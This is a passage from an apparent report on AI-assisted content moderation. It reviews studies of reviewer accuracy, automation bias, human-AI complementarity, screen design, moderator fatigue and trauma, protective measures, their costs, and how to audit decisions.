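| Similar to labelled posts | 34.6% | 80% | 87% | 72% | 86% |
| Already labelled | 83.7% | 88% | 97% | 87% | 98% |

The researchers judged all the posts from verified organisations harmless, and neither model flagged any of them. Precision rises with the share of harmful posts, as expected, because false positives make up more of the flagged posts when violations are rare.

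This test is weaker evidence of how accurate people are, because the researchers' own labels were the standard. Two of them judged each post and a third settled disagreements. The first two had a kappa of 0.81, which would mean they agreed on about 92% of posts if the figure refers to the choice between safe and unsafe. On that assumption, the third researcher overruled each of them on about 4% of posts on average, while Gemini 3.5 differed from the final answer on about 7% of all 4,000 posts. The comparison favours the researchers, since their votes helped to set the final answer. They work at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, Saarland University and the French institute Inria.

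In a study at Zefr, Levi and colleagues scored human reviewers on 1,500 videos that were about drugs, alcohol and tobacco, about death and conflict, or for children. The reviewers watched at most the first minute of each video. Judging by the published scores, which probably overstate their accuracy, they missed about 25 of the 823 risky videos and wrongly flagged about 16 safe ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash missed only about 16 risky videos but wrongly flagged about 154 safe ones, at about 6% of the reviewers' cost. GPT-4o missed 36% of the risky videos about death and conflict but wrongly flagged few safe ones.

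Some of the models' mistakes came from a misleading word. All six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two also put a lawn care company's video called "grass dealer" in that category. But every model recognised the subject of a video showing a fictional serial killer, which the first reviewer missed.

People without professional experience can be much less accurate than software. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, raters checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini for factual errors. The raters were recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and had passed a general competence check. They were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time. The researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, although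 under a good escalation policy raters should report when they are unsure.

### Why reviewers miss rare violations

People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage. Someone who has seen hundreds of harmless items in a row expects the next one to be harmless too, so they stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they flag something. Moderators interpret meaning as well as search for objects, so the effect may be larger or smaller in their work. Tiredness is a separate problem that can affect reviewers however many violations they see.

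AI screening makes violations more common in the content reviewers see. In the worked example, 0.3% of all posts break a rule, but 21% of the posts in the review queue do. Deodhar and colleagues describe a similar change at Google, where violations were very uncommon in live traffic but appeared in 13% to 20% of the videos that the software had flagged for a possible violation. Reviewers should therefore miss fewer violations in a sorted queue than in unsorted traffic.

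Only about one in 3,300 of the posts that the software lets through breaks a rule, so the prevalence effect should be strongest when people audit these posts. If auditors missed 30% of the violations, a service that extrapolated from their findings would estimate that 210 violations a day get past the software, when the true number is 300. The service can measure the share that auditors miss by adding known violations to the audit sample and counting how many they find.

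Reviewers in the Zefr comparison had 97% recall, but that may not hold in a stream where one video in 300 is risky. More than half of the videos in the comparison were risky, so the reviewers had constant reminders of what they were looking for.

### What a panel adds

The staffing estimates put the error rate of a three-reader majority at 2.8% if each reader is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

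3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Whether a panel of three readers is worth paying for depends on the cost of an error. If each reading costs $0.20 and each error costs $5, one reader costs $0.70 a post, including the expected cost of errors, and three cost $0.74. If each error costs $20, one reader costs $2.20 a post and three cost $1.16. Three readers become cheaper than one when an error costs more than about $5.56.

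These figures hold only if readers never share a misunderstanding. Suppose half of each reader's errors come from a policy clause that everyone misreads in the same way. All the readers are then wrong together on 5% of posts, and voting cannot correct those errors. The majority of three is wrong on 5.8% of posts, about twice the rate for independent readers.

| Arrangement | Error rate | Cost per post at $5 an error | Cost per post at $20 an error |
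|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 10% | $0.70 | $2.20 |
| Three readers, independent errors | 2.8% | $0.74 | $1.16 |
| Two readers and a tie-breaker, independent errors | 2.8% | $0.58 | $1.00 |
| Three readers, half of errors shared | 5.8% | $0.89 | $1.75 |
| Two readers and a tie-breaker, half of errors shared | 5.8% | $0.71 | $1.57 |
| One reader after the service fixes the clause | 5.3% | $0.46 | $1.25 |

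In this example, rewriting the misread clause helps more than adding two readers, because a single reader who understands it makes slightly fewer errors than a panel of three who don't, with a third of the reading. A service can look for such clauses by comparing panel decisions with an expert's and examining the posts where the expert disagreed with a unanimous panel.

The DeepMind fact-checking study suggests that shared errors are common. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings on average, and taking the majority raised accuracy from 75.1% to only 80.6%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of five raters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 90% of the time. Shared misunderstandings may not explain the whole shortfall, because some sentences are harder for everyone. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, who had become more practised,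 the average individual was right 82.7% of the time, more often than the earlier majority vote. However, the better raters may also have been more likely to keep taking part.

A panel can also include AI models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of three-person committees with those of two models, Sonnet and Gemini, on questions that included factual claims, cultural knowledge and unsafe plans by AI agents. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.60, while the correlation between a model's errors and a committee's was 0.41. The committees were slightly less accurate than Sonnet (62.5% against 65.3%), but they were a more useful second opinion than another model because their errors overlapped less with the first model's.

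### How a suggestion changes the reviewer's judgement

These calculations assume that the reviewer's error rate is fixed, but it can change when the reviewer sees the AI's verdict, because automation bias can lead reviewers to accept wrong suggestions. Suppose a reviewer who is wrong on 10% of posts when working alone is wrong on only 4% when shown a correct verdict, but on 30% when shown a wrong one. Whether showing the verdicts raises or lowers the reviewer's total errors then depends on how often the AI is wrong.

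| Share of AI verdicts that are wrong | Reviewer's error rate alone | Reviewer's error rate with the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 23% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 10% | 11.8% |
| 79% | 10% | 24% |

The suggestion nearly halves reviewers' errors on posts that the software classifies well. But services mostly escalate posts that it classifies badly, and on those the same suggestion increases errors. The last row shows the example service's queue, where 79% of the flagged posts are permitted. Reviewers who treated the flag itself as a verdict would make more than twice as many mistakes there as they would if they didn't know which posts the software had flagged. A trial on ordinary posts could therefore lead a service to adopt a screen that makes decisions on escalated posts worse.

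Automation bias is also hard to prove in an individual case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that under the EU's AI Act, human overseers are meant to protect fundamental rights as well as catch inaccurate outputs. In hiring, for example, the company that supplies a system and the company that uses it may disagree about what is fair, and without an agreed answer it is hard to tell whether an overseer deferred too much to the system. The paper concludes that expert testimony is the only workable form of proof for now.

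*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on combined performance. It reviews 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and compares people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. It reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.23) but better than people alone (g = 0.64). A trial that compares assisted reviewers only with unassisted ones can therefore show an improvement even when the software would have done better by itself.

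The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI did, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments covered by the review, an AI model identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people working alone reached 55%, and people who saw the model's predictions reached 69%. With photographs of birds, the model scored 73%, people scored 81% and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI.

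Combinations of people and AI also did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks where people chose between fixed options, which is what moderators usually do. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found the same pattern in *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering 420 papers on generative models. Combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each step.

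The earlier review found that showing people the AI's reasons made no significant difference. In the updated review, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but only in comparison with people working alone. If the AI is usually right, persuasive explanations can produce that gain even when people follow them without thinking. Experiments in which people and AI did separate parts of the work had better results on both comparisons. The researchers warn that other features of the experiments may explain these patterns.

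### Keeping the two judgements separate

A service can avoid influencing its reviewers by collecting their judgements without showing them the AI's answer. It then chooses between the reviewer's judgement and the AI's. The aim is human-AI complementarity, where the combination is more accurate than either people or AI alone.

Jain and colleagues made fact-checking more accurate by using human ratings where the AI was less confident. They ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the same answer. They accepted the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote of human raters for the other 280 sentences. On those, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% with AI alone to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct ratings out of 1,918 sentences. The researchers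 chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller.

Two later studies, both involving Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, found much smaller gains. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions of knowledge, long texts and deception. Choosing between the human and AI answers by confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so perfect choices could have added at most 8.9 percentage points. The AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, which made those questions hard to find.

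In Shi and colleagues' larger test, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of 3,957 questions. Always picking the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human or AI answers. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

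The DeepMind study benefited from an AI whose confidence was fairly well calibrated and from people who remained reasonably accurate on the sentences where the AI was unsure. A service can check for both before it hires anyone. It can take the posts on which its model is least confident, have people judge them without seeing the model's answers, and compare both sets of decisions with an expert's. If people are no better than the model on those posts, escalating the posts will not improve accuracy. None of the three studies used trained moderators, who might do better than people recruited online.

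### Whether people correct a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a model that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men. The rest used a "fair" model that ignored both. Participants who received recommendations knew which model they came from.

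Participants followed the fair and biased models equally often. The fair model reduced gender bias in the final choices but not nationality bias, and participants tended to prefer applicants from their own country. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the biased model, and some participants overrode the fair model to follow their own preferences.

Automation bias is too simple an explanation for this, because the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, according to an account of the experiment by EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Joint Research Centre. With two applicants to choose from, a person who ignores a recommendation will still match it about half the time. The participants' main failing was treating good and bad advice alike. Money may also have influenced their choices. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well, and the discriminatory model predicted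 performance more accurately, at about 92% compared with 85% for the fair one.

In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing that guidance and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A moderation service could show each reviewer how often they uphold the software's flags in different dialects, and how often an expert agrees with their decisions. A reviewer who upholds 90% of flags in one dialect and 40% in another would have a reason to recheck those decisions.

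Hiring differs from moderation, and the participants saw only a short profile of each applicant. Still, the result suggests that a service may not be able to rely on reviewers to catch a bias it hasn't told them how to recognise.

### What to put on the reviewer's screen

Screen designs differ in how strongly they push a reviewer towards the AI's answer. Jain and colleagues compared ten versions of their fact-checking screen, each with a separate group of raters, on the sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters.

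| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that improved accuracy overall. It helped raters when the AI was right and did not mislead them when the AI was wrong. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters most when the AI was right, but misled them enough when it was wrong to cancel the gain. Adding the AI's confidence score did not fix this. Showing an argument for each answer made no significant difference, perhaps because raters ignored the arguments. When the researchers combined quoted evidence with their 62% threshold and several ratings per sentence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

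A moderation screen could highlight the sentence that triggered a flag and show the relevant rule, the earlier messages and the source of any quotation, without adding a label such as "likely hate speech". Reviewers may still overlook whatever the software doesn't highlight, as with highlighted policy clauses.

Suggesting several possible answers instead of one worked badly in Shi and colleagues' test. Raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. On questions that Sonnet had got wrong when tested by itself, the human committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On questions it had got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. The total barely changed because the committees corrected about 220 fewer of Sonnet's errors but gained about 190 correct answers on questions it had got right. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but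 another on the list was right, raters seldom found the right one. The researchers did not design the comparison to prove that the suggestions caused the change.

A second method split each question into smaller parts and had people fill in those where the AI's confidence was low. It similarly lowered accuracy on cases the AI got wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset the AI had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly checking its work. Both methods made raters less likely to recognise detailed unsafe plans. Some forms of help also made raters much slower without reliably making them more accurate.

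Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's suggestion is another way to protect their judgement. Jain and colleagues cite research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI, but a second look takes time. If reconsidering a post took six seconds, reconsidering all 12,670 posts in the worked example would add 21 hours of work a day, or more than two and a half shifts. Showing the AI's answer only when it differs from the reviewer's would add only about two hours if they differed on a tenth of posts. Shi and colleagues recommend testing this approach on answers that the AI gets wrong with high confidence, since those may never reach a person when posts are selected for review by confidence.

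Finding the relevant moment in a long video takes much of a reviewer's time. Deodhar and colleagues first gave Google's reviewers a line graph along the video's timeline, with peaks where software predicted a violation. Precision and recall improved. Reviewers also needed 14% less time for rule-breaking videos longer than 10 minutes and 20% less for those longer than half an hour.

The researchers then replaced the graph with marked segments that reviewers could accept or reject. The new version covered 18 policies instead of seven and raised recall for violence by a further 35% relative to the graph. Reviews took 3% longer than with the graph, but reviewers marked 24% more segments per video, which gave the software more examples to learn from.

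Reviewers accepted 35% of the suggested segments, so they were clearly not accepting everything. The researchers had set the software so that at least 40% of its suggestions should be correct, but these figures do not show whether reviewers accepted the right ones. Google's policies include hundreds of specific violations, and a reviewer who jumps from one marked segment to the next may miss violations that the suggestions do not cover. Deodhar and colleagues acknowledge this risk. A service could measure it by comparing assisted reviewers with experts on those violations.

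The best information to show reviewers may also change as they gain experience. Jain and colleagues found that quoted evidence no longer gave the more practised raters a significant benefit, and that showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. A service should therefore repeat its tests with experienced staff and be ready to remove aids that helped them as beginners.

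## Fatigue and harm to reviewers

The calculations so far use the same error rate for a reviewer's first hour of a shift, the last hour and after two years in the job. Three separate processes could change that rate. Attention may fall during long periods of monitoring. Judgement may become stricter or more lenient after many similar items. Distressing material can also harm reviewers psychologically, which matters even if their accuracy does not suffer. A service needs to know which process is affecting its reviewers, because a short break may restore attention but will not cure post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

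### Attention over a shift

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half-hour. Later experiments found similar declines in performance on other monotonous tasks. This may be because sustained watching is tiring, or because monotony lets the mind wander.

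Moderation differs from Mackworth's task, in which observers waited for a faint signal that vanished if they missed it. A moderator reads every post for meaning and makes a decision on it. About one post in five in the example queue breaks a rule, so violations come up regularly. The closest match to Mackworth's task is an audit of posts that the software let through, where violations are so rare that the prevalence effect would add to the misses.

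Skilled screening work doesn't always show the decline in attention. In a trial covering about 1.2 million women in England's breast screening programme, two readers examined each batch of X-rays. For some batches, the second reader read the X-rays in the opposite order, so that the two would not be tired at the same point. If attention fell during a batch, this should have helped, but the readers found no more cancers than when both used the same order. However, the batches were short compared with a moderator's shift.

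Some evidence from simulated moderation suggests that reviewing tires people quickly. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 80 people in South Korea to review 100 news comments each, half of them hateful. Fatigue scores rose significantly in all four groups, including the two fastest, which took only 18 minutes on average. Part of the rise may have other causes, because participants watched a one-minute meditation video before the first measurement and no group reviewed only harmless comments for comparison. The scores are also self-reported, and people who feel tired don't necessarily make more mistakes.

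### Judgement that drifts

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions wears people down until they fall back on the easiest option. For a moderator, that might be accepting the software's suggestion. The best-known evidence, published in 2011, comes from parole hearings in Israel. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and the rate recovered after a meal break. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, tended to come last before a break. Judges may also have avoided starting long cases just before a break, and successful requests usually took longer.

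Later results are mixed. The idea of decision fatigue draws on a theory that self-control is a limited resource, and when 23 laboratories repeated a test of that theory in 2016, they found almost no effect. Nurses on a Scottish telephone health line made more cautious decisions the longer they had gone without a break. But researchers who planned their analysis of Swedish health calls before seeing the results found no sign of decision fatigue. So a service has no good reason to assume that its reviewers get worse simply because they have made many decisions.

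Reviewers may also judge each item against those they have recently seen. In experiments published in 2018, people sorted coloured dots into blue and purple. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants began to call some purple dots blue. Their definitions of threatening faces and unethical research proposals widened in the same way when those became rarer. A moderator who moves from a queue of violent content to a milder one might start removing posts they used to allow. This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, and it is unclear which effect would be stronger in content moderation.

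### Signs of fatigue in review data

When reviewers' attention falls, they should miss more violations and their decision times should vary more. If their judgement is drifting, they may decide faster, approve more of the software's suggestions or agree with each other less often on identical posts. Reviewers who are psychologically harmed may miss work, resign or become unwilling to open certain queues.

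Each of these signs has innocent explanations. Reviewers get faster with practice, should approve more suggestions when the software improves, and will agree less when posts become more ambiguous. Comparing morning and evening decisions is also misleading if users post different things at night.

A fairer test would give reviewers posts that experts have already judged, mixed in at random times during the shift. To reliably detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%, a service would need about 700 of these posts in the first hour of shifts and another 700 in the last. If 16 reviewers each saw five an hour, that would take about nine days.

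### How common psychological harm is

Most research on moderators' mental health consists of surveys in which they rate their own symptoms. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports a survey at an international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. It used the CORE-10, which has ten questions about distress in the past week. Zevo Health, which sells wellbeing services for moderators, describes a study of American and international moderators in which interviewers also assessed the American group and a comparison group.

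The strongest claims come from a lawsuit in Kenya against Meta and its contractor Samasource, which reviewed Facebook posts. A psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, examined former moderators, and their lawyers filed his reports in December 2024. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) gives the main figures.

| Group | Method | Comparison group | Result |
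|---|---|---|---|
| 160 moderators at one company (Spence and DeMarco) | Questionnaire | None | 24% had moderate to severe distress |
| International moderators (Zevo Health) | Screening for probable illness | None given | 26% probable PTSD, 49% probable depression |
| American moderators (Zevo Health) | Screening and interviews | Yes | 26% probable PTSD, 42% probable depression |
| 144 former moderators in Kenya (Stockwell) | Psychiatrist's assessment | None | 81% had "severe" PTSD |

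These percentages are not directly comparable. A questionnaire can suggest that someone probably has PTSD, but only a clinical assessment can diagnose it. The groups also differ in who took part. About 80% of the entertainment company's moderators answered, so it is less likely that mainly unhappy people responded. An earlier survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, recruited people anonymously online and found moderate to severe distress in 35%. The lower figure at the entertainment company could reflect a better sample, milder content or less time in the job, which averaged only 21 months. Surveys of current staff also miss anyone who became too ill to continue.

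The Kenyan assessments have the opposite problem, because 144 of the 185 people in the lawsuit volunteered to be assessed, and all had an interest in the outcome. If 81% of those 144 had severe PTSD, that is about 117 people, or at least 63% of everyone in the lawsuit. The result cannot be extended to moderators who did not sue, but it is still evidence of serious illness in a large number of people. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, Kanyanya said that many were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after stopping the work. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* reports that the diagnoses also included generalised anxiety disorder and major depression. Meta declined to comment on the medical reports because of the lawsuit.

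Only the American study in the table can help separate the effects of moderation from those of ordinary life. According to Zevo Health, current mood disorders were more than eight times as common among the study's moderators as in the comparison group, and major depression at some point in life was more than twice as common. Some may have been ill before they took the job, so the comparison does not prove that moderation caused the whole difference.

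Other clinical and interview evidence describes what the illness is like but cannot show how common it is. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one patient with PTSD at a Barcelona hospital. *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (2023) reports a range of symptoms from interviews with 11 people whose work exposed them to child sexual abuse material.

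### Exposure and working conditions

Moderators who see distressing content every day report worse symptoms than those who see it less often. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, daily exposure was associated with a distress score 4.7 points higher than exposure less than once a month, on a scale of 0 to 40. For weekly or monthly exposure, the score was only about 0.2 points higher. Spence and DeMarco describe this as a dose-response effect, meaning that more exposure brings more harm, but in their figures distress seems to rise substantially only with daily exposure.

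The survey cannot establish this, because moderators reported how often they saw content they personally found distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more of the same queue upsetting. If true, it would be encouraging for a service that can spread distressing work among its staff.

Offering moderators counselling does not guarantee that it helps them. Moderators who used the entertainment company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering), but their overall distress was not significantly lower. About 61% of all participants said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it improved their mental health. Those who worried about its confidentiality were markedly more distressed. The worry may add to their distress, or people with more to keep private may worry more about confidentiality.

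Moderators with little job security can have reason to hide symptoms from a manager or a company counsellor, because they may expect retaliation. The Kenyan case grew out of an earlier lawsuit by a moderator who alleged that Samasource dismissed him for organising protests against working conditions. Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the claimants, says that all 260 moderators at the Nairobi site later lost their jobs as punishment for complaining about pay and conditions.

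Moderation may be no worse than the other jobs open to moderators. At the entertainment company, 89 of the moderators had previously worked in customer support, and half of them said their wellbeing had improved since the move.

### Softening hateful text

HateBuffer, the system that Park and colleagues tested, is meant to protect moderators by changing the text they see. It hides the name of the group under attack and replaces offensive phrases with milder ones, and moderators can click to see the originals. In one comment that blamed women for Korea's "downfall", it changed that word to "embarrassing moment". The language model GPT-4o wrote the alternatives, and the researchers picked the best by hand, a check that a live system would not have.

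The 80 participants formed four groups of 20, and each group saw a different version of the same comments. Mood scores ran from −24 to 24, with higher numbers meaning more positive feelings.

| What participants saw | Fall in mood | Rise in fatigue | Accuracy | Recall | Minutes for 100 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10.1 | 6.5 | 79% | 62% | 18.1 |
| Target hidden | 8.0 | 4.0 | 75% | 54% | 18.1 |
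| Offensive phrases softened | 10.2 | 5.6 | 80% | 67% | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on request | 10.7 | 6.8 | 79% | 71% | 25.2 |

HateBuffer did not significantly improve mood or reduce fatigue after the task. The differences in accuracy and recall were not significant either, so the rise in recall from 62% to 71% may be due to chance. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects. Both groups that saw softened phrases clearly took longer, by about 40%, than those that saw the original text.

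Nevertheless, three-quarters of the participants who saw only softened phrases said the softer wording helped their mental wellbeing, and all three groups that saw altered text rated the hateful comments as less severe. Park and colleagues suggest that spending longer on each comment and having to imagine its original wording cancelled the benefit. They also point out that the session was much shorter than a working day, so a longer trial might show a benefit. Only 11 participants had ever moderated an online community.

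Changing the text can also hide evidence. Some participants who could not see the originals kept comments that they later wanted to delete, once they learned that a hidden or softened word was a slur. A similar problem could arise on appeal, because the user would be defending the original words to someone who had judged a milder version.

### Blur, greyscale and better breaks

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested greyscale and blurred images in a live review operation at Google. Moderators worked with normal images for two weeks and then with one of the altered versions for another two. Greyscale increased their positive feelings without harming their work, while blur reduced positive feelings and irritated them. Neither changed negative feelings. Since everyone saw the normal images first, some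 of the improvement with greyscale may have come from moderators expecting it to help.

Blur can also make decisions less accurate when reviewers can't remove it. Paid volunteers classified heavily blurred images much less accurately than clear ones. Those who could uncover part of an image by pointing at it were as accurate and as fast as people who saw the originals, and they reported less exhaustion.

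In larger simulations, with more than 300 volunteers each, neither blur nor greyscale reduced anxiety, negative feelings or unwanted memories of the images. The result was the same when volunteers chose how to view the images, although 70% chose the originals, most often because they wanted to judge accurately. These simulations used a fixed level of blur, so they do not rule out a benefit from letting reviewers adjust each image. Meta told Stockwell that its moderators can view graphic content blurred or in black and white, but this does not show that the option prevents harm.

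Showing reviewers pleasant material has had conflicting results. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook and Cai (2022) asked more than 300 experienced moderators to judge 200 invented posts and showed them pictures of baby animals or impressive landscapes during breaks. The pictures had little effect. People who had worked in moderation longer had stronger negative experiences, which Cook and Cai take as a sign that the harm accumulates. Park and colleagues had better results with video in *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions*. Of the six techniques they tested, showing positive videos between the distressing ones and making the footage look like a cartoon significantly reduced negative emotions. Park and colleagues note that they paired the positive videos with footage of car accidents, while Cook and Cai's posts contained racism, sexism and threats, which may explain the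 difference.

Some online guides advise people to imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. *No evidence of protection* (2026) tested this on 202 volunteers in simulated moderation and found that it did not reduce psychological harm.

### When software takes the easy posts

If software handles the easy posts, hard ones make up a larger share of what reviewers see. Whether the hard posts are also more distressing depends on which posts the software handles. A reviewer would see about two violations in a shift of 800 randomly chosen posts and about 170 in a shift of 800 flagged posts. The table shows what happens if the software in the example also removes half of the violations it flags, correctly clears 5,000 harmless posts, or does both.

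| What the software decides alone | Posts left for people | Shifts needed | Violations per reviewer per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the flagged posts | 12,670 | 16 | 170 |
| 1,350 clear violations | 11,320 | 14 | 95 |
| 5,000 harmless posts | 7,670 | 10 | 282 |
| Both | 6,320 | 8 | 171 |

Automatically clearing harmless posts saves the most staff, but each remaining reviewer sees more violations. Automatically removing clear violations reduces the number each reviewer sees and may spare them the most graphic material. The figures assume that reviewers keep the same pace, which is unlikely if the remaining posts are harder. Many violations, such as spam, are also tedious rather than disturbing.

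Milder posts can also tire reviewers. Park and colleagues cite research in which commercial moderators often preferred a few severe cases to a large volume of mildly offensive ones, because the mild ones took more time and thought. *Impact of moderate severity content on moderator well being*, from TaskUs, which supplies moderators to other companies, examines how less severe content affects staff in the United States and the Philippines. The study is qualitative, so it does not measure how much a changed queue affects people. A direct test would record the same reviewers' symptoms and errors before and after software took over part of their queue. The surveys of moderators do not do this either.

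A service that automates more of its review can at least track how many distressing posts each reviewer sees per shift. If it reports only the total number of posts sent to reviewers, the workload will seem lighter even when each reviewer is seeing more distressing posts.

### What protection costs in throughput

Breaks and lower quotas reduce the number of posts a team can review. Park and colleagues cite a recommended break of 7.5 minutes after every 50 minutes of review. European rules for airport X-ray screeners are stricter and normally require at least 10 minutes away from the images after 20 minutes of continuous viewing. The table applies both schedules and two other measures to the example queue, which takes 127 hours of review a day at $20 an hour. The last column shows how far the reviewers' 10% error rate would have to fall for each measure to pay for itself if each error costs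 $5.

| Measure | Extra hours a day | Extra cost a day | Fall in error rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5-minute break after 50 minutes | 19 | $380 | 0.6 points |
| 10-minute break after 20 minutes | 63 | $1,270 | 2 points |
| Quota of 80 posts an hour instead of 100 | 32 | $630 | 1 point |
| Softened text with originals on request | 15–50 | $300–$1,000 | 0.5–1.6 points |

The range for softened text depends on whether softening adds about four seconds per post, as in the HateBuffer experiment, or 39% to review time. The 10-minute breaks would cost much less if reviewers spent them on other useful work, as airport screeners can. A service that already plans for six and a half hours of review in an eight-hour shift can fit in the 7.5-minute breaks without hiring anyone.

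Accuracy is one reason to pay for these measures. Another is a service's duty to avoid injuring its staff, which can be expensive to breach. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court that attributed a moderator's mental illness to the job, and a psychological injury case that Meta settled.

Rotation and exposure limits cost less because they redistribute distressing work without reducing the total amount of work done. Suppose a fifth of the flagged posts are graphic, which is about 25 hours of review a day. Three reviewers could handle these posts full time. With a limit of two hours each, 13 people would share the work, but all 13 would see graphic posts every day they worked. If the whole team of 23 took turns, each person would spend about one full shift a week on graphic posts and see none on the other days.

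The survey at the entertainment company slightly supports the weekly arrangement, since daily exposure was associated with the most distress. However, it did not compare eight hours in one day with the same time spread over a week. Rotation also exposes people who would otherwise have avoided the material, and it requires training everyone in the rules for graphic content. If a language has only one reviewer, rotation is impossible, so the service has to limit that person's exposure in other ways, such as automatically removing the clearest violations or accepting a longer queue.

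## Checking decisions and adjusting the balance

A service can learn its real error rates only by having people check a sample of its decisions. Each kind of check misses some errors, so the service needs several kinds.

| Check | What it can measure | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Blind second review | How often reviewers differ | Mistakes both reviewers make |
| Test items with known answers | Reviewers' errors against an expert standard | Problems that the test items don't cover |
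| Random sample of automatic removals | Wrongful removals | Missed violations |
| Random sample of items let through | Missed violations | Rare violations, unless the sample is huge |
| Appeals | Some of the wrongful removals | Removals that nobody contests |

### Checking the reviewers

In a blind second review, another person judges the post without knowing the first decision. How often the two disagree gives a rough estimate of the error rate. If two reviewers are each wrong on 10% of posts and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 18%, so a service that sees 18% disagreement can estimate an error rate of 10% for each reviewer.

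Shared mistakes make this estimate too low. If half of each reviewer's errors come from a clause that everyone misreads, the two disagree on only about 9.5% of posts. The same calculation then gives an error rate of 5%, half the true figure.

Test items can reveal these shared mistakes because experts have already decided the answers. The service mixes these items into the ordinary queue so that reviewers treat them like any other post, and replaces them before reviewers start to recognise them. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) also warn in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that software will look better than it is if developers have tuned it on the test set. They add that software, reviewers and auditors may all misread a policy in the same way, and then none of these checks will reveal the error. Including some experts from outside the review operation reduces that risk.

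### How many items to sample

To measure wrongful removals, a service draws automatic removals at random and has people judge them blind. The number it needs depends on the error rate it expects and the margin it will accept:

sample size = 1.96² × error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ margin²

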